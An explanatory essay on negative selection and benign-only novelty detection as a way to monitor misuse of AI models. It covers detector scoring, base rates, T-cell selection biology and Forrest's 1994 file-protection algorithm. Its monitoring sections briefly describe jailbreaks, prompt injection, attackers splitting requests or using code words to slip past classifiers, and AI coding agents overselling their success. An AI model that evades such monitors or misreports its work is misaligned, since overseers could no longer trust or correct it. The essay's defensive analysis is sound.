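# Negative selection as a template for novelty detection: can detectors trained only on benign behaviour catch unseen misuse of AI models?

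## The detection problem and how a detector is scored

Novelty detection, or anomaly detection, is the task of picking out items that differ from a set of normal examples. Banks use it to stop card payments unlike a customer's usual ones, and computer-security researchers have used it since the 1980s to find break-ins in system logs. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem. Some users want help with fraud or weapons, and some send jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Models also misbehave without any push from the user, for example by reporting unfinished work as done. The companies therefore run monitors, programs that read the traffic and flag suspected misuse or misbehaviour.

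The detection problem is whether a monitor fitted only to ordinary use can flag a kind of misuse or misbehaviour that nobody has yet described. The immune system is one reason to hope that it can. The thymus, a gland in the chest, destroys T cells that react to the body's own molecules, and the surviving cells can respond to germs the body has never encountered. In 1994, computer scientists copied this procedure under the name negative selection. They generated candidate detectors at random, discarded every one that reacted to normal material and kept the rest. In this literature, the normal material is called *self* and everything else is called *non-self*.

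### Lists, labels and normal examples

The simplest monitor is a list of known attacks, which Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) called signature detection. This method finds known attacks quickly, but it has trouble with unknown ones and needs frequent updates. Lists suit material that circulates unchanged, and they remain in use. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes using blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation alongside a classifier to find child sexual abuse material.

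A classifier trained on labelled examples of good and bad inputs can correctly classify inputs that were not in its training data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one in production. The company writes plain-language rules about what its model may and may not help with, generates synthetic examples from the rules, and trains the classifier on those. Tests of how well such classifiers generalise have given mixed results. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. At a setting that flags 1% of harmless inputs, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in one public benchmark and 2% in another. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from the benchmark where it did well. But the detector that led both of Liu's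 agent benchmarks had no training data in common with either; its developers had trained it on inputs in the style that agents receive. So a labelled classifier can catch attacks that were absent from its training data, provided they arrive in a familiar form. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes, small classifiers that read a model's inner activations, reach near-perfect accuracy on held-out parts of familiar data sets but fail to generalise to malicious prompts from elsewhere.

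A benign-only detector learns only from normal examples. Axelsson calls this strategy anomaly detection. It treats everything unusual as suspect, so it needs no description of the attack. But if the detector keeps learning after deployment, an attacker can gradually train it to accept his activity as normal. The normal examples also have to be clean, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) warns that undetected anomalies in the training data distort the boundary of what counts as normal.

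According to the same review, including known attacks in the training data, where they exist, can improve detection significantly. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests a detector that learns to reconstruct a model's internal representations of safe inputs and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. But adding unsafe examples to its training brought no consistent improvement, and the paper suggests that such examples bias the detector towards the particular attacks they contain. The findings are compatible if known attacks help only to the extent that future attacks resemble them.

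### Modelling self or storing its complement

There are two ways to turn normal examples into a detector, and only one of them is negative selection.

The direct way is to model self and flag whatever lies far from it. *A Unifying Review* writes p⁺(x) for the probability density of normal data at a point x, and defines anomalies as the points where p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for a small threshold τ. p⁺ is usually unknown, so the builder estimates it from examples, or estimates only the edge of the region where it is high. This works if normal data occupy a small, bounded part of the space, which the review calls the concentration assumption. The assumption puts no such limit on anomalies.

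Negative selection proper stores detectors for non-self, the complement of self. The system flags an item when at least one detector matches it, according to a matching rule the builder has chosen. A model of self flags a very strange item by default, because it is far from everything normal, but a set of negative detectors flags it only if some detector covers that part of the space. The detectors' coverage is the share of non-self that they match.

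*Immuno-VLM* (Fang, Fang and Ji, 2026), a recent system for images, comes close to true negative selection. It uses a language model to describe things that resemble a known class but don't belong to it, such as a wolf or a robot dog for the class "dog". It turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be compared with those for images, and discards any of these "antibodies" that is too close to the class itself. Without that check, synonyms remained among the antibodies ("missile" for the class "projectile") and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 12%. The final score is the image's similarity to the nearest known class minus a multiple of its similarity to the nearest antibody, so the system models both self and non-self.

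Its antibodies are also far from random. According to Fang and colleagues, in a space of d dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity of at least ε with a given class, positive or negative, is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). The antibodies they keep have similarities between 0.3 and 0.7, and the embeddings have at least 512 dimensions. For a similarity of 0.3 in 512 dimensions, the bound is about two in ten billion, so a random generator would almost never produce a usable candidate. Using random noise in place of the written descriptions improved detection only slightly compared with using no antibodies.

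Most current benign-only detectors for language models take the direct approach, which shares the immune system's premise but not its mechanism. It is also hard to tell how a defence works from an immune-related name. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) collects the jailbreaks it has detected and trains on them, and *From static to adaptive* (2025) builds a memory of past cases with components modelled on dendritic cells and helper T cells. Both copy immune memory, which the body acquires after an infection has begun.

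### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which an item gets a flag. Suppose a detector scores 100 bad items and 1,000 harmless ones, with these invented results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Bad items flagged (of 100) | Harmless items flagged (of 1,000) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 1% |
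| 0.7 | 95 | 80 | 95% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 99 | 300 | 99% | 30% |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of bad items that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Two further measures compare detectors whose operators would choose different thresholds. FPR@95, here 8%, is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of bad items. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. It equals the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Using straight lines to join the three points in the table and the two corners where the detector flags nothing or everything gives an AUROC of about 0.98.

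Papers define FPR@95 differently. *Rainproof* (2022), on text generators, counts odd items as the positive class, which gives the meaning above. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ordinary images as the positive class. Its FPR@95 is therefore a miss rate, the share of odd images the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. For the invented detector, that rate would be between 5% and 10%.

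AUROC also averages over thresholds that no operator would use. Liu prefers the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, because a deployed monitor receives far more harmless inputs than bad ones. This detection rate can still overstate how well the detector would work in deployment if the tester picks the threshold using the same harmless data as the test, as Liu acknowledges doing.

### When bad items are rare

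At the strictest threshold in the table, 90 of the 100 flags are correct. That proportion depends on how common bad items are, and in the test set they are one in eleven. Suppose the same detector read a million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 was bad. It would flag 90 of the 100 bad conversations and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones. That is about 10,000 false flags, so fewer than 1% of all its flags would be correct.

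In general, if π is the base rate (the share of items that are bad), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

This share is the detector's precision. When π is tiny, it depends almost entirely on f. In the example, a perfect detection rate would catch ten more cases of misuse a day but still leave precision under 1%.

People who hear that a detector is 99% accurate tend to overlook how rare its target is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson worked out the consequences for intrusion detection, using the example of a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that flagged all twenty of those records would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000,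 about 2% would be real. Axelsson cites studies of plant operators which suggest that people stop believing an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The anomaly detectors whose published results Axelsson plotted had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. However, Axelsson grants that an intruder who stays for a while produces many unusual events, so a monitor may get several chances to detect the intrusion.

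A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is a plausible order of magnitude for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of distress, not misuse, but the same arithmetic applies to a monitor. Other problems are much more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that AI coding agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of a set of public sessions. At that rate, about 62% of the invented detector's flags would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a base rate of 8%, taken from the rate of malicious user queries. At 8%, 89% of the invented detector's flags would be correct. Yet none of the models tested met even the benchmark's lenient standard, which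 required them to catch at least 75% of the bad cases and be right in at least 70% of their flags.

Where bad items really are rare, the obvious remedy is to lower the false-alarm rate. Anthropic reports that its newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. With that rate and the same 90% detection rate, the million-conversation example would produce about 500 false alarms and 90 catches, so roughly 15% of flags would be real. However, these classifiers were trained on labelled examples of harm, and a benign-only detector would have to match their performance without such examples.

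Another remedy is to check flagged conversations with a second detector. Anthropic's system uses a first screen that takes little compute, then sends whatever it flags to a stronger classifier. If a second detector with the same 90% and 1% rates checked the first one's flags, and its errors were independent, 81 real cases and about 100 false ones would remain. Full independence is unlikely, because a harmless conversation unusual enough to trigger one detector may well trigger the other. Anthropic did find, however, that its screen and its separate classifier each caught cases the other missed.

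The acceptable false alarm rate also depends on what happens after a flag. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, so users still got an answer. Anthropic accepted many false positives because it was more worried about the model helping someone with a biological weapon. A later update cut the number of diverted queries by about 85%.

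### Novelty and harm

A detector trained only on benign behaviour measures how unusual behaviour is, while the scores above measure how well it identifies harm. It can detect unusual behaviour well and still score poorly, because it may flag harmless behaviour that is new and miss harmful behaviour that looks ordinary.

New kinds of harmless requests appear all the time, such as questions about a programming language released last week. *A Unifying Review* uses cats to distinguish kinds of departure from normal. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty that should change the definition of normal. The review then treats all three alike because the methods for detecting them are essentially the same. How many false alarms harmless novelty causes depends on the features the detector uses. *Learning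 to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks* tested its detector on difficult but harmless questions about topics far from its training data, and they scored about the same as ordinary safe inputs. This is some evidence that a detector can ignore a change of topic if its representation separates topic from intent.

Harm that looks ordinary is harder to detect because there may be nothing unusual to measure. Anthropic notes that capable attackers disguise dangerous biology as routine research, and that legitimate and dangerous work can overlap even without disguise, since makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Attackers also split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model write "food flavorings" to refer to chemical reagents. Each piece may be typical of normal traffic, so only the combination might be unusual.

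This limits novelty detection however good the detector is. If a detector recognised novelty without error, its detection rate for harm would be the share of harmful items that are new, and its false-alarm rate would be the share of harmless items that are new. If those shares were 70% and 2%, the detector would catch 70 of the 100 bad conversations in the same million and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

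## How the thymus removes self-reactive T cells

Each T cell carries many copies of a single receptor, the molecule it uses to recognise its target. The body builds these receptors largely at random and then tests them in the thymus. The first test removes cells whose receptors don't work, and the second, negative selection, removes cells whose receptors react too strongly to the body's own molecules. The computer procedure copies only the random generation and the second test. The biological version lets through many self-reactive cells, so the body relies on other controls after T cells leave the thymus.

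### Random receptors

The genes for the T cell receptor come in pieces. A developing T cell joins a V segment to a J segment to make one half of the receptor, the alpha chain, and V, D and J segments to make the other half, the beta chain. Enzymes trim the cut ends and insert random DNA letters at the joints, and these insertions add far more variety than the choice of segments does. Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*, counted every combination and arrived at 7.7 × 10⁴⁶ possible DNA sequences. Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues (2020), in *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?*, give a more cautious figure of over 10¹⁵ possible receptors.

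Most of those sequences almost never occur. Sodi and colleagues used a statistical model of the joining process to generate a million chains of each kind, and estimated that two receptors made at random would be identical with probability 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The effective size of the repertoire is the reciprocal, about 2 × 10¹³, which is the number of equally likely receptors that would give the same probability of a match.

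Even this smaller number exceeds the roughly 10¹¹ naive T cells (cells that have not yet met their target) in an adult, so a person can carry only a small fraction of the possible receptors. Wortel and colleagues put the number of different receptors in a person at 10⁷ or more. Sodi and colleagues now put it above 10⁸, or about 1,000 cells per receptor on average. These estimates rest on small samples and tend to be too low. When Sodi and colleagues simulated a body with nearly 10¹¹ different receptors, a few of them shared by very many cells, a standard estimator gave only about 10⁸.

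A small sample of receptors can still cover many targets because each receptor reacts to more than one, a property called cross-reactivity. Wortel and colleagues cite an experimental estimate that a receptor reacts to about one in 30,000 of the protein fragments it might encounter. At that rate, 10⁸ random receptors would include about 3,000 that react to any given fragment.

### Two tests in the thymus

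T cells react to short fragments of proteins, called peptides, rather than to whole germs. Other cells cut proteins into peptides and display them on their surface, in the groove of an MHC molecule. Class I MHC molecules display peptides from inside the cell, typically nine amino acids long, to CD8 T cells, which can kill the cell that displays them. Class II molecules display peptides to CD4 T cells, which direct other immune cells. These peptides come from material that specialised cells have taken in. Healthy cells constantly display peptides from the body's own proteins, called self peptides.

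Selection begins in the cortex, the outer layer of the thymus, with positive selection. An immature T cell, or thymocyte, needs a signal through its receptor to survive there, so it dies if its receptor cannot bind any of the body's own combinations of MHC and peptide. *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection* (Yates, 2014) reviews measurements, mostly from mice, and reports that 75–80% of thymocytes fail at this point.

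The survivors move to the inner part of the thymus, the medulla, where most negative selection takes place. A moderate signal allows the thymocyte to mature, and a strong one usually kills it. According to *To Be or Not to Be* (Zúñiga, 2026), the strong signal raises the level of a protein called Bim, which causes other proteins to form pores in the cell's mitochondria. A molecule leaks out through the pores and starts a chain of reactions that destroys the cell.

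This test can remove a T cell that reacts to insulin only if the thymus contains insulin. The AIRE gene solves much of this problem by switching on genes in the epithelial cells of the medulla for proteins that otherwise occur only in particular tissues. Some of these epithelial cells also switch on many of the genes typical of another cell type, such as muscle or gut-lining cells. Zúñiga describes mice in which researchers had deleted a gene required by the thymus cells that mimic hormone-secreting cells. These mice had antibodies against stomach and thyroid proteins in their blood.

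Strongly self-reactive thymocytes most often die, but some CD4 cells instead become regulatory T cells, which suppress the responses of other T cells. The location of the self protein in the body seems to influence the outcome. *Mechanisms of Direct and Indirect Presentation of Self-Antigens in the Thymus* describes experiments in which proteins present throughout the body led to massive deletion of reactive thymocytes, while proteins confined to certain tissues mostly produced regulatory cells. Strongly self-reactive CD8 thymocytes can survive in other ways, and some of the survivors settle in the gut lining, where they are unresponsive.

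According to Yates, 5% or less of the thymocytes that enter selection mature. Many studies estimate that 20–50% of those that pass positive selection also survive negative selection, though one study of the CD4 lineage put the figure as high as 90%. On most estimates, then, more thymocytes die because their receptors are useless than because they react to self.

### How much of self one cell meets

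To guarantee that a T cell is harmless, the thymus would have to test it against every self peptide the body displays. *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* (Mora and Walczak, 2023) estimates that there are between 60,000 and 300,000 of these peptides, assuming 20,000 genes with 300 candidate peptides each, of which MHC molecules display 1–5%. A thymocyte in a mouse has four or five days for this testing, enough to meet about 500 of the cells that display the peptides. *Where AIRE we now?* notes that any one medullary cell produces only some of the tissue proteins that AIRE controls, so each cell the thymocyte meets displays only part of the full set.

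Mora and Walczak cite an indirect estimate that a thymocyte tests fewer than 7,000 peptides, at most about a tenth of all self peptides. Wortel and colleagues give a range of 10³ to 10⁵ peptides from earlier work, and Sodi and colleagues suggest that a human thymocyte tests 1–5% of self peptides.

As a rough estimate, if a receptor reacts to one peptide in 30,000, a random receptor will react to an average of 2 to 10 of the 60,000 to 300,000 self peptides. If these reactions are independent, the chance that it reacts to none is between 14% (e⁻²) and 0.005% (e⁻¹⁰). Testing against all self peptides would therefore destroy at least 86% of the receptors that reach the medulla, and possibly nearly all of them. Testing against 7,000 would destroy only 21%, but more than four-fifths of the survivors would still react to at least one self peptide they were not tested against.

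The predicted loss of 21% is also too low, since most of the studies that Yates reviews find losses of 50–80%. A thymocyte that met 30,000 peptides would have a 37% chance of survival, which fits those studies and lies within the range that Wortel and colleagues give. The assumption of independence may also be wrong, because similar peptides bind the same receptors. A later simulation examined whether this lets incomplete selection protect self peptides that the thymus never showed. But the general difficulty does not depend on these exact figures. Van den Berg and Molina-París (2003) argued in *Thymic Presentation of Autoantigens and the Efficiency of Negative Selection* that negative selection can reduce self-reactivity but can hardly abolish it if a new receptor typically recognises many self peptides.

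### Self-specific T cells in healthy people

Experiments on engineered mice may have made the thymus look more efficient at deleting self-reactive T cells than it is, according to Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Clonal Deletion Prunes, but does not Eliminate Self-Specific αβ CD8+ T Lymphocytes*. A large share of the T cells in these mice carried the same self-reactive receptor, and deletion was massive. However, researchers had usually taken that receptor from a T cell that responded unusually well to its target. For decades, most immunologists believed that the thymus removed nearly all self-reactive T cells, and much of the evidence came from these mice.

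Yu and colleagues counted the T cells in healthy people's blood that recognise particular self and foreign peptides. They attached fluorescent labels to MHC molecules that held one chosen peptide, then used magnets to concentrate the T cells that bound them. In a test, the method recovered 80% of target cells that made up about one in five million CD8 T cells. The foreign peptides came from HIV, hepatitis C, cytomegalovirus and bird flu, which the donors had almost certainly never had. Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million CD8 T cells were specific to each foreign peptide. For four self peptides, two of them targets in autoimmune disease, the frequency was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million in most samples.

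That comparison cannot show how many self-specific cells the thymus had removed, because the starting numbers may have differed. So Yu and colleagues also counted T cells specific for a peptide from SMCY, a protein that the Y chromosome encodes, which is self for men and non-self for women. On average, one CD8 T cell in 200,000 was specific for the peptide in nine men, against about one in 68,000 in seven women. They left out an eighth woman, who had recently given birth to a son and had one in 350. If the men would have had as many of these cells as the women without deletion, they had lost about two-thirds of them. Once grown in the laboratory, the men's remaining cells killed male target cells about as efficiently as the women's did.

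Later animal studies agree that some self-reactive T cells escape the thymus, but disagree about how many it deletes. *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage* found that mice lacking a particular self peptide had only about 1.4 times as many T cells specific for it as ordinary mice. *Humanized Mice Reveal New Insights Into the Thymic Selection* found deletion of human T cells to be "profound yet incomplete". But in that study, T cells specific for a single peptide made up nearly half of all CD8 T cells in the blood when the peptide was absent, so the doubts about earlier engineered mice apply to it too.

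Another approach is to compare the receptors that fail selection with those that pass. Mora and Walczak describe a study that trained classifiers on receptor sequences from dying and mature mouse T cells, and the classifiers could not distinguish the two groups. This might mean that deletion is imprecise, but it might also be an artefact, because the study read the alpha and beta chains separately and what a receptor binds depends on both together.

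Incomplete deletion preserves T cells that may be needed to recognise foreign peptides. If the thymus removed every self-reactive cell, it might remove every receptor that matched a particular foreign peptide, because they all also matched self. Immunologists call such a gap a hole in the repertoire. Other researchers had proposed that one variant of a hepatitis C peptide fell into such a hole, but Yu and colleagues found T cells specific for that variant about as often as for the original peptide. They then tried all twenty amino acids at the same position, and in most of the blood samples they found T cells for every version. They suggest that evolution favoured broad coverage because infections killed more children and young adults than autoimmunity did. They tested only one position in one peptide, but Sodi and colleagues also found little evidence of holes when they reviewed the wider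 literature.

### When AIRE fails

People without a working AIRE gene develop autoimmune polyglandular syndrome type 1 (APS-1), a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own glands and other tissues. Lamah, Althubaiti and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical, genetic, and immunologic features of APS-1 patients from the Middle East*, reviewed 883 published patients and added 18 of their own. In the published cases, the disease began at a median age of four. Three problems are characteristic of it, and these were their frequencies among the 667 patients who had at least one of them:

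| Problem | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Failure of the parathyroid glands, which control calcium | 86.4% |
| Candidiasis, a yeast infection of the skin, nails or mouth | 82.1% |
| Failure of the adrenal glands | 73.0% |

Less common problems among the 677 patients with detailed records included hair loss (25%), thyroid disease (13%) and diabetes (8%). Patients usually have several problems at once. *Lessons From Prospective Longitudinal Follow-up of a French APECED Cohort*, which uses the name APECED for the disease, found a median of seven in its 25 patients.

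APS-1 is strong evidence that displaying tissue proteins in the thymus prevents autoimmunity, but it does not show how much of the protection comes from deletion. AIRE also helps produce regulatory T cells. *AIRE's Complex Role Beyond Promiscuous Gene Expression* reports that patients have fewer of these cells, or cells that work less well, and Lamah and colleagues found low numbers in their patients. The low rates of thyroid disease and diabetes also suggest that other mechanisms protect many organs when AIRE fails.

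### Controls outside the thymus

Yu and colleagues estimate that a man has about a million T cells specific for the SMCY peptide alone. Nearly every cell in his body carries the gene for the protein this peptide comes from, so the false alarms would be disastrous if each of those T cells attacked whenever it met its target.

One control is the need for a second signal, called costimulation. To activate, a naive T cell needs one signal through its receptor and another through the surface molecule CD28, which binds CD80 and CD86 on the cell that displays the peptide. Zúñiga notes that the second signal matters most when few receptors are engaged or when they bind weakly. Cells that display peptides to naive T cells carry much more CD80 and CD86 during an infection, so a self peptide in healthy tissue usually provides the first signal without the second. Some computer-security systems later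 imitated this two-signal requirement.

A T cell that receives only the first signal can become anergic, meaning it survives but no longer multiplies properly when it meets its target. Yu and colleagues found such a state in their healthy donors. They took equal numbers of self-specific and foreign-specific cells from each of five people and stimulated both with the matching peptides and an antibody that supplies the second signal by activating CD28. The foreign-specific cells multiplied, and the self-specific cells declined in number. The result was the same with a different set of peptides and three more donors. Because the second signal was present, the self-specific cells must already have been less responsive. A stronger artificial stimulus did make them multiply. Yu and colleagues think that a severe infection might do the same, which would make these cells useful as a reserve but could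 also help explain why autoimmune disease sometimes follows an infection.

Regulatory T cells also restrain self-reactive T cells. They make up about 5–10% of CD4 T cells, and Mora and Walczak report that self-reactive T cells multiply when researchers remove the regulatory cells. *CD4+ T Cell Tolerance to Tissue-Restricted Self Antigens* (Legoux et al., 2015) found that in mice, regulatory cells rather than deletion prevented responses to proteins of the lung and intestine. Suppression keeps the self-reactive cells available as detectors, but it is less durable than deletion. Repeated exposure to the protein broke tolerance that relied on regulatory cells but not tolerance that relied on deletion.

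Mora and Walczak also discuss a control that depends on how many T cells react to the same peptide. T cells release and sense chemical signals, so a response may start only when enough of them react. In one model, partial deletion leaves 10–30 T cells for a typical self peptide and 50–100 for a foreign one, and a threshold of about 40 separates the two. This would explain how a thymus that removes only some self-reactive cells could still prevent autoimmunity. But the starting numbers vary widely. If a self peptide began with 200 specific T cells and half were deleted, it would have as many left as a foreign peptide that began with 100. Mora and Walczak conclude that other controls must exist.

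### The danger model

In 1994, the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that damage causes the displaying cells to provide the second signal. In her danger model, cells that are under stress or die from injury release molecules that activate nearby displaying cells, and T cells then respond to the peptides those cells display. Foreign material that does no damage would provoke no response. The model offers a simple explanation of why the body tolerates food and a fetus, both of which contain non-self proteins, and why it often fails to attack an early tumour.

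Defenders of self/non-self discrimination reply that the second signal is a response to non-self. Charles Janeway argued in 1989 that displaying cells carry inherited receptors for molecules common to many microbes and absent from the body's own cells. On this view, the immune system distinguishes infectious non-self from non-infectious self, and food and fetuses provoke no attack because they are not infectious.

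Transplants are harder for the danger model to explain. Surgery does much the same damage whether a kidney comes from an identical twin or a stranger, yet the recipient's immune system normally accepts the twin's kidney and attacks the stranger's unless drugs prevent it. Matzinger can answer that damage only starts the response, and that the recipient has few active T cells against a twin's tissue. That answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the thymus and other controls have already dealt with self-reactive cells. Biologists have since found innate receptors for microbial molecules and others for molecules that damaged cells release, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about which kind of signal matters more in a given response.

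More radically, *The adaptation model of immunity* proposes that the thymus removes defective T cells, not self-reactive ones as such. Defective cells here are those that cannot survive the stress of a signal through their receptor. In support, the paper cites the abundance of self-specific cells that Yu and colleagues found. But the smaller number of SMCY-specific cells in men fits either account, because those cells receive a signal from the SMCY peptide during development only in men.

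### "Without prior knowledge of pathogens"

Writers on artificial immune systems often say that T cells detect pathogens without prior knowledge of them. This is a fair description of how the receptors arise, because gene segments join regardless of which germs are in circulation, and the thymus tests the resulting receptors only against self. Yu and colleagues found T cells that recognise a bird flu peptide in people who had almost certainly never been exposed to the virus.

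Negative selection is a poor description of the whole immune response. The innate receptors that Janeway predicted are encoded in inherited genes and recognise features that many pathogens share, such as a component of the outer membrane of many bacteria. When they detect one, the cell displaying peptides puts more CD80 and CD86 on its surface, which give a T cell that recognises one of those peptides its second signal. The inherited receptors therefore provide general information about pathogens, and the T cells' randomly generated receptors provide the specific match. A purified foreign protein often provokes only a weak response by itself, even though the body has T cells that recognise it, so vaccine makers add an adjuvant, a substance that activates the innate system.

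## The 1994 algorithm for detecting changed files

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a program that protects files against computer viruses. Its method is modelled on the random generation and deletion of T cells. The program records what a clean file looks like and then checks for any change, whereas most virus detectors of the time searched for signatures of known viruses.

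A fixed file is about the easiest kind of self to work with, because the program can read all of it and it isn't supposed to change. As long as the file is clean when the program makes its detectors, an unchanged file never causes a false alarm. The main question is therefore how many changes the detectors catch, whether from a virus or a legitimate update.

### Making the detectors

The program cuts the file into strings of equal length, called self strings. Its detectors are random strings of the same length that have passed negative selection against the self strings. The program then regularly compares the detectors with the file, and any match means that the file has changed.

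If only identical strings matched, each detector could catch only one string, and a useful set of detectors would be enormous. Forrest and colleagues therefore used a looser rule from theoretical immunology called r-contiguous matching. Two strings match if they have the same symbols in at least r consecutive positions. The smaller r is, the more strings each detector matches.

Their small example protects the 16 bits 1011011100110000, using four-bit strings and r = 2. The self strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The program generates three candidates:

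| Candidate | Comparison with self | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | Same as 0000 in the last three places | Discarded |
| 1100 | Same as 0000 in the last two places | Discarded |
| 1101 | Never the same as a self string in two neighbouring places | Kept |

Suppose a virus changes 1011 to 1001. The detector 1101 matches the new string in the last two places, so the program raises an alarm. If the virus changes 0011 to 0010 instead, the detector doesn't match and the program misses the change. It also misses deletions, because removing a string from the file leaves no new string for the detectors to match.

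### How many detectors and how many candidates

The number of detectors depends on how often two random strings match. Forrest and colleagues give this probability as

P_M ≈ m^(−r) [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1],

where m is the number of symbols in the alphabet, l is the length of the strings and r is the length of the run that counts as a match. The strings agree in their first r places with probability m^(−r), which accounts for the 1 in the brackets. A run can also begin at any of the l − r later starting places, if the strings differ in the place before it, which has probability (m − 1)/m, and then agree for r places. The formula is accurate only when m^(−r) is small.

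Most of the experiments used binary strings (m = 2) with l = 32 and r = 8. The formula then gives 13/256, or about 0.051, and the exact value is 0.0502.

Let P_f be the probability that every detector misses a random new string. One detector misses it with probability 1 − P_M, so if the detectors are independent, N_R of them all miss it with probability (1 − P_M)^(N_R), which is roughly e^(−P_M·N_R). Setting this equal to P_f and solving gives the number of detectors needed:

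N_R = −ln P_f / P_M.

For a 10% chance of a miss, this is 2.303/0.0502, so 46 detectors are enough.

The program has to generate many more candidates than that, because most of them match self. If there are N_S self strings, a random candidate avoids all of them with probability (1 − P_M)^(N_S). The number of candidates needed is therefore

N_R0 = −ln P_f / (P_M (1 − P_M)^(N_S)).

N_S appears in the second result but not in the first. A detector has about a 5% chance of matching a random new string however long the file is, so the same 46 detectors should be enough for a longer file. But each additional self string eliminates another 5% of the remaining candidates, so the number of candidates needed to produce those 46 detectors doubles with every 13 or 14 strings added to the file.

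Forrest and colleagues tested these predictions on random self strings. In each of 1,000 trials per file size, they generated 46 detectors, replaced one self string with a random string and checked whether any detector matched it. These are three of their results:

| Self strings | Candidates predicted | Candidates needed, on average | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 69 | 91.5% |
| 64 | 1,243 | 1,253 | 87.6% |
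| 128 | 33,561 | 34,915 | 84.3% |

The largest of these files held only 512 bytes. For a file of one kilobyte, the formula predicts about 24 million candidates.

Detection also fell below the 90% target as the file grew. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997) say in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection* that this happens because the detectors are not really independent. A larger self leaves fewer strings that can serve as detectors, so the ones the program finds overlap more and cover less.

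Forrest and colleagues found that a matching rule with P_M of about 1/N_S needs the fewest candidates. For 128 self strings, such a rule would cut the candidates from about 34,000 to about 800 but raise the number of detectors from 46 to about 295. Setting P_M this way makes the number of detectors grow with the number of self strings.

Some growth is unavoidable even with a fixed rule. D'haeseleer and colleagues point out that a set of detectors that separates self from nearly everything else must contain information about self, and a larger self takes more information to describe. For random self strings, they derive a minimum of

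N_R ≥ N_S · log₂(1/P_f) / (l · log₂ m).

With 32-bit strings and a 10% miss rate, 46 detectors are fewer than this minimum once there are more than about 440 self strings. So the number of detectors can stay constant only while the file is small.

Forrest and colleagues thought the method's main advantage came from using it on many computers. Each computer would generate its own detectors, so one computer might catch a change that another missed. If each of N computers misses a change with probability P_f, and the misses are independent, all of them miss it with probability P_f^N. For example, if two computers each miss 10% of changes, 1% of changes would escape both.

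### Tests on programs and a virus

For a more realistic test, Forrest and colleagues compiled C programs for a SPARC processor and replaced each instruction with one of 104 characters. The program they protected had 37 strings of 32 characters. With so many possible characters, two random strings rarely have the same character at a given position, so the researchers could set r to 1.

Large changes were easy to detect. Adding a short loop to the source code and recompiling it shifted everything after the new instructions, which altered all the later strings. Two detectors caught this change 74% of the time. A single-character change was much harder to detect. With 50 detectors it was caught 38% of the time, and with 100 detectors, 76%.

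They also infected DOS programs with a real virus called Timid, which alters a program's first five bytes and adds 300 bytes to the end. One program, more.com, had 655 self strings of 32 bits. With r = 9, two detectors caught the infection in 73% of trials, five caught it in 89%, and ten caught it every time.

Finding those ten detectors took about 7,300 candidates on average, while the formula would have predicted about 100 million. Forrest and colleagues attribute such differences to real programs not being random. The strings in a real program resemble one another, so many of them rule out the same candidates.

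The good detection rates are less impressive than they look, because the virus added about 76 new strings and the detectors needed to match only one. If those strings had been random, two detectors would have had about a 98% chance of matching at least one, by the same formula, instead of the 73% observed. The virus's strings were apparently harder to detect than random ones, probably because the virus and the program are both machine code and the surviving detectors are strings unlike the program's code.

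### Changes that are not random

The coverage formula gives the chance of catching a string drawn at random from all possible strings. An attacker's strings aren't random, because he writes working code and may also try to avoid detection. D'haeseleer and colleagues recommend calculating P_f from the changes one expects, if their distribution is known. That is sensible, but it requires some knowledge of future attacks, which the method was meant to do without.

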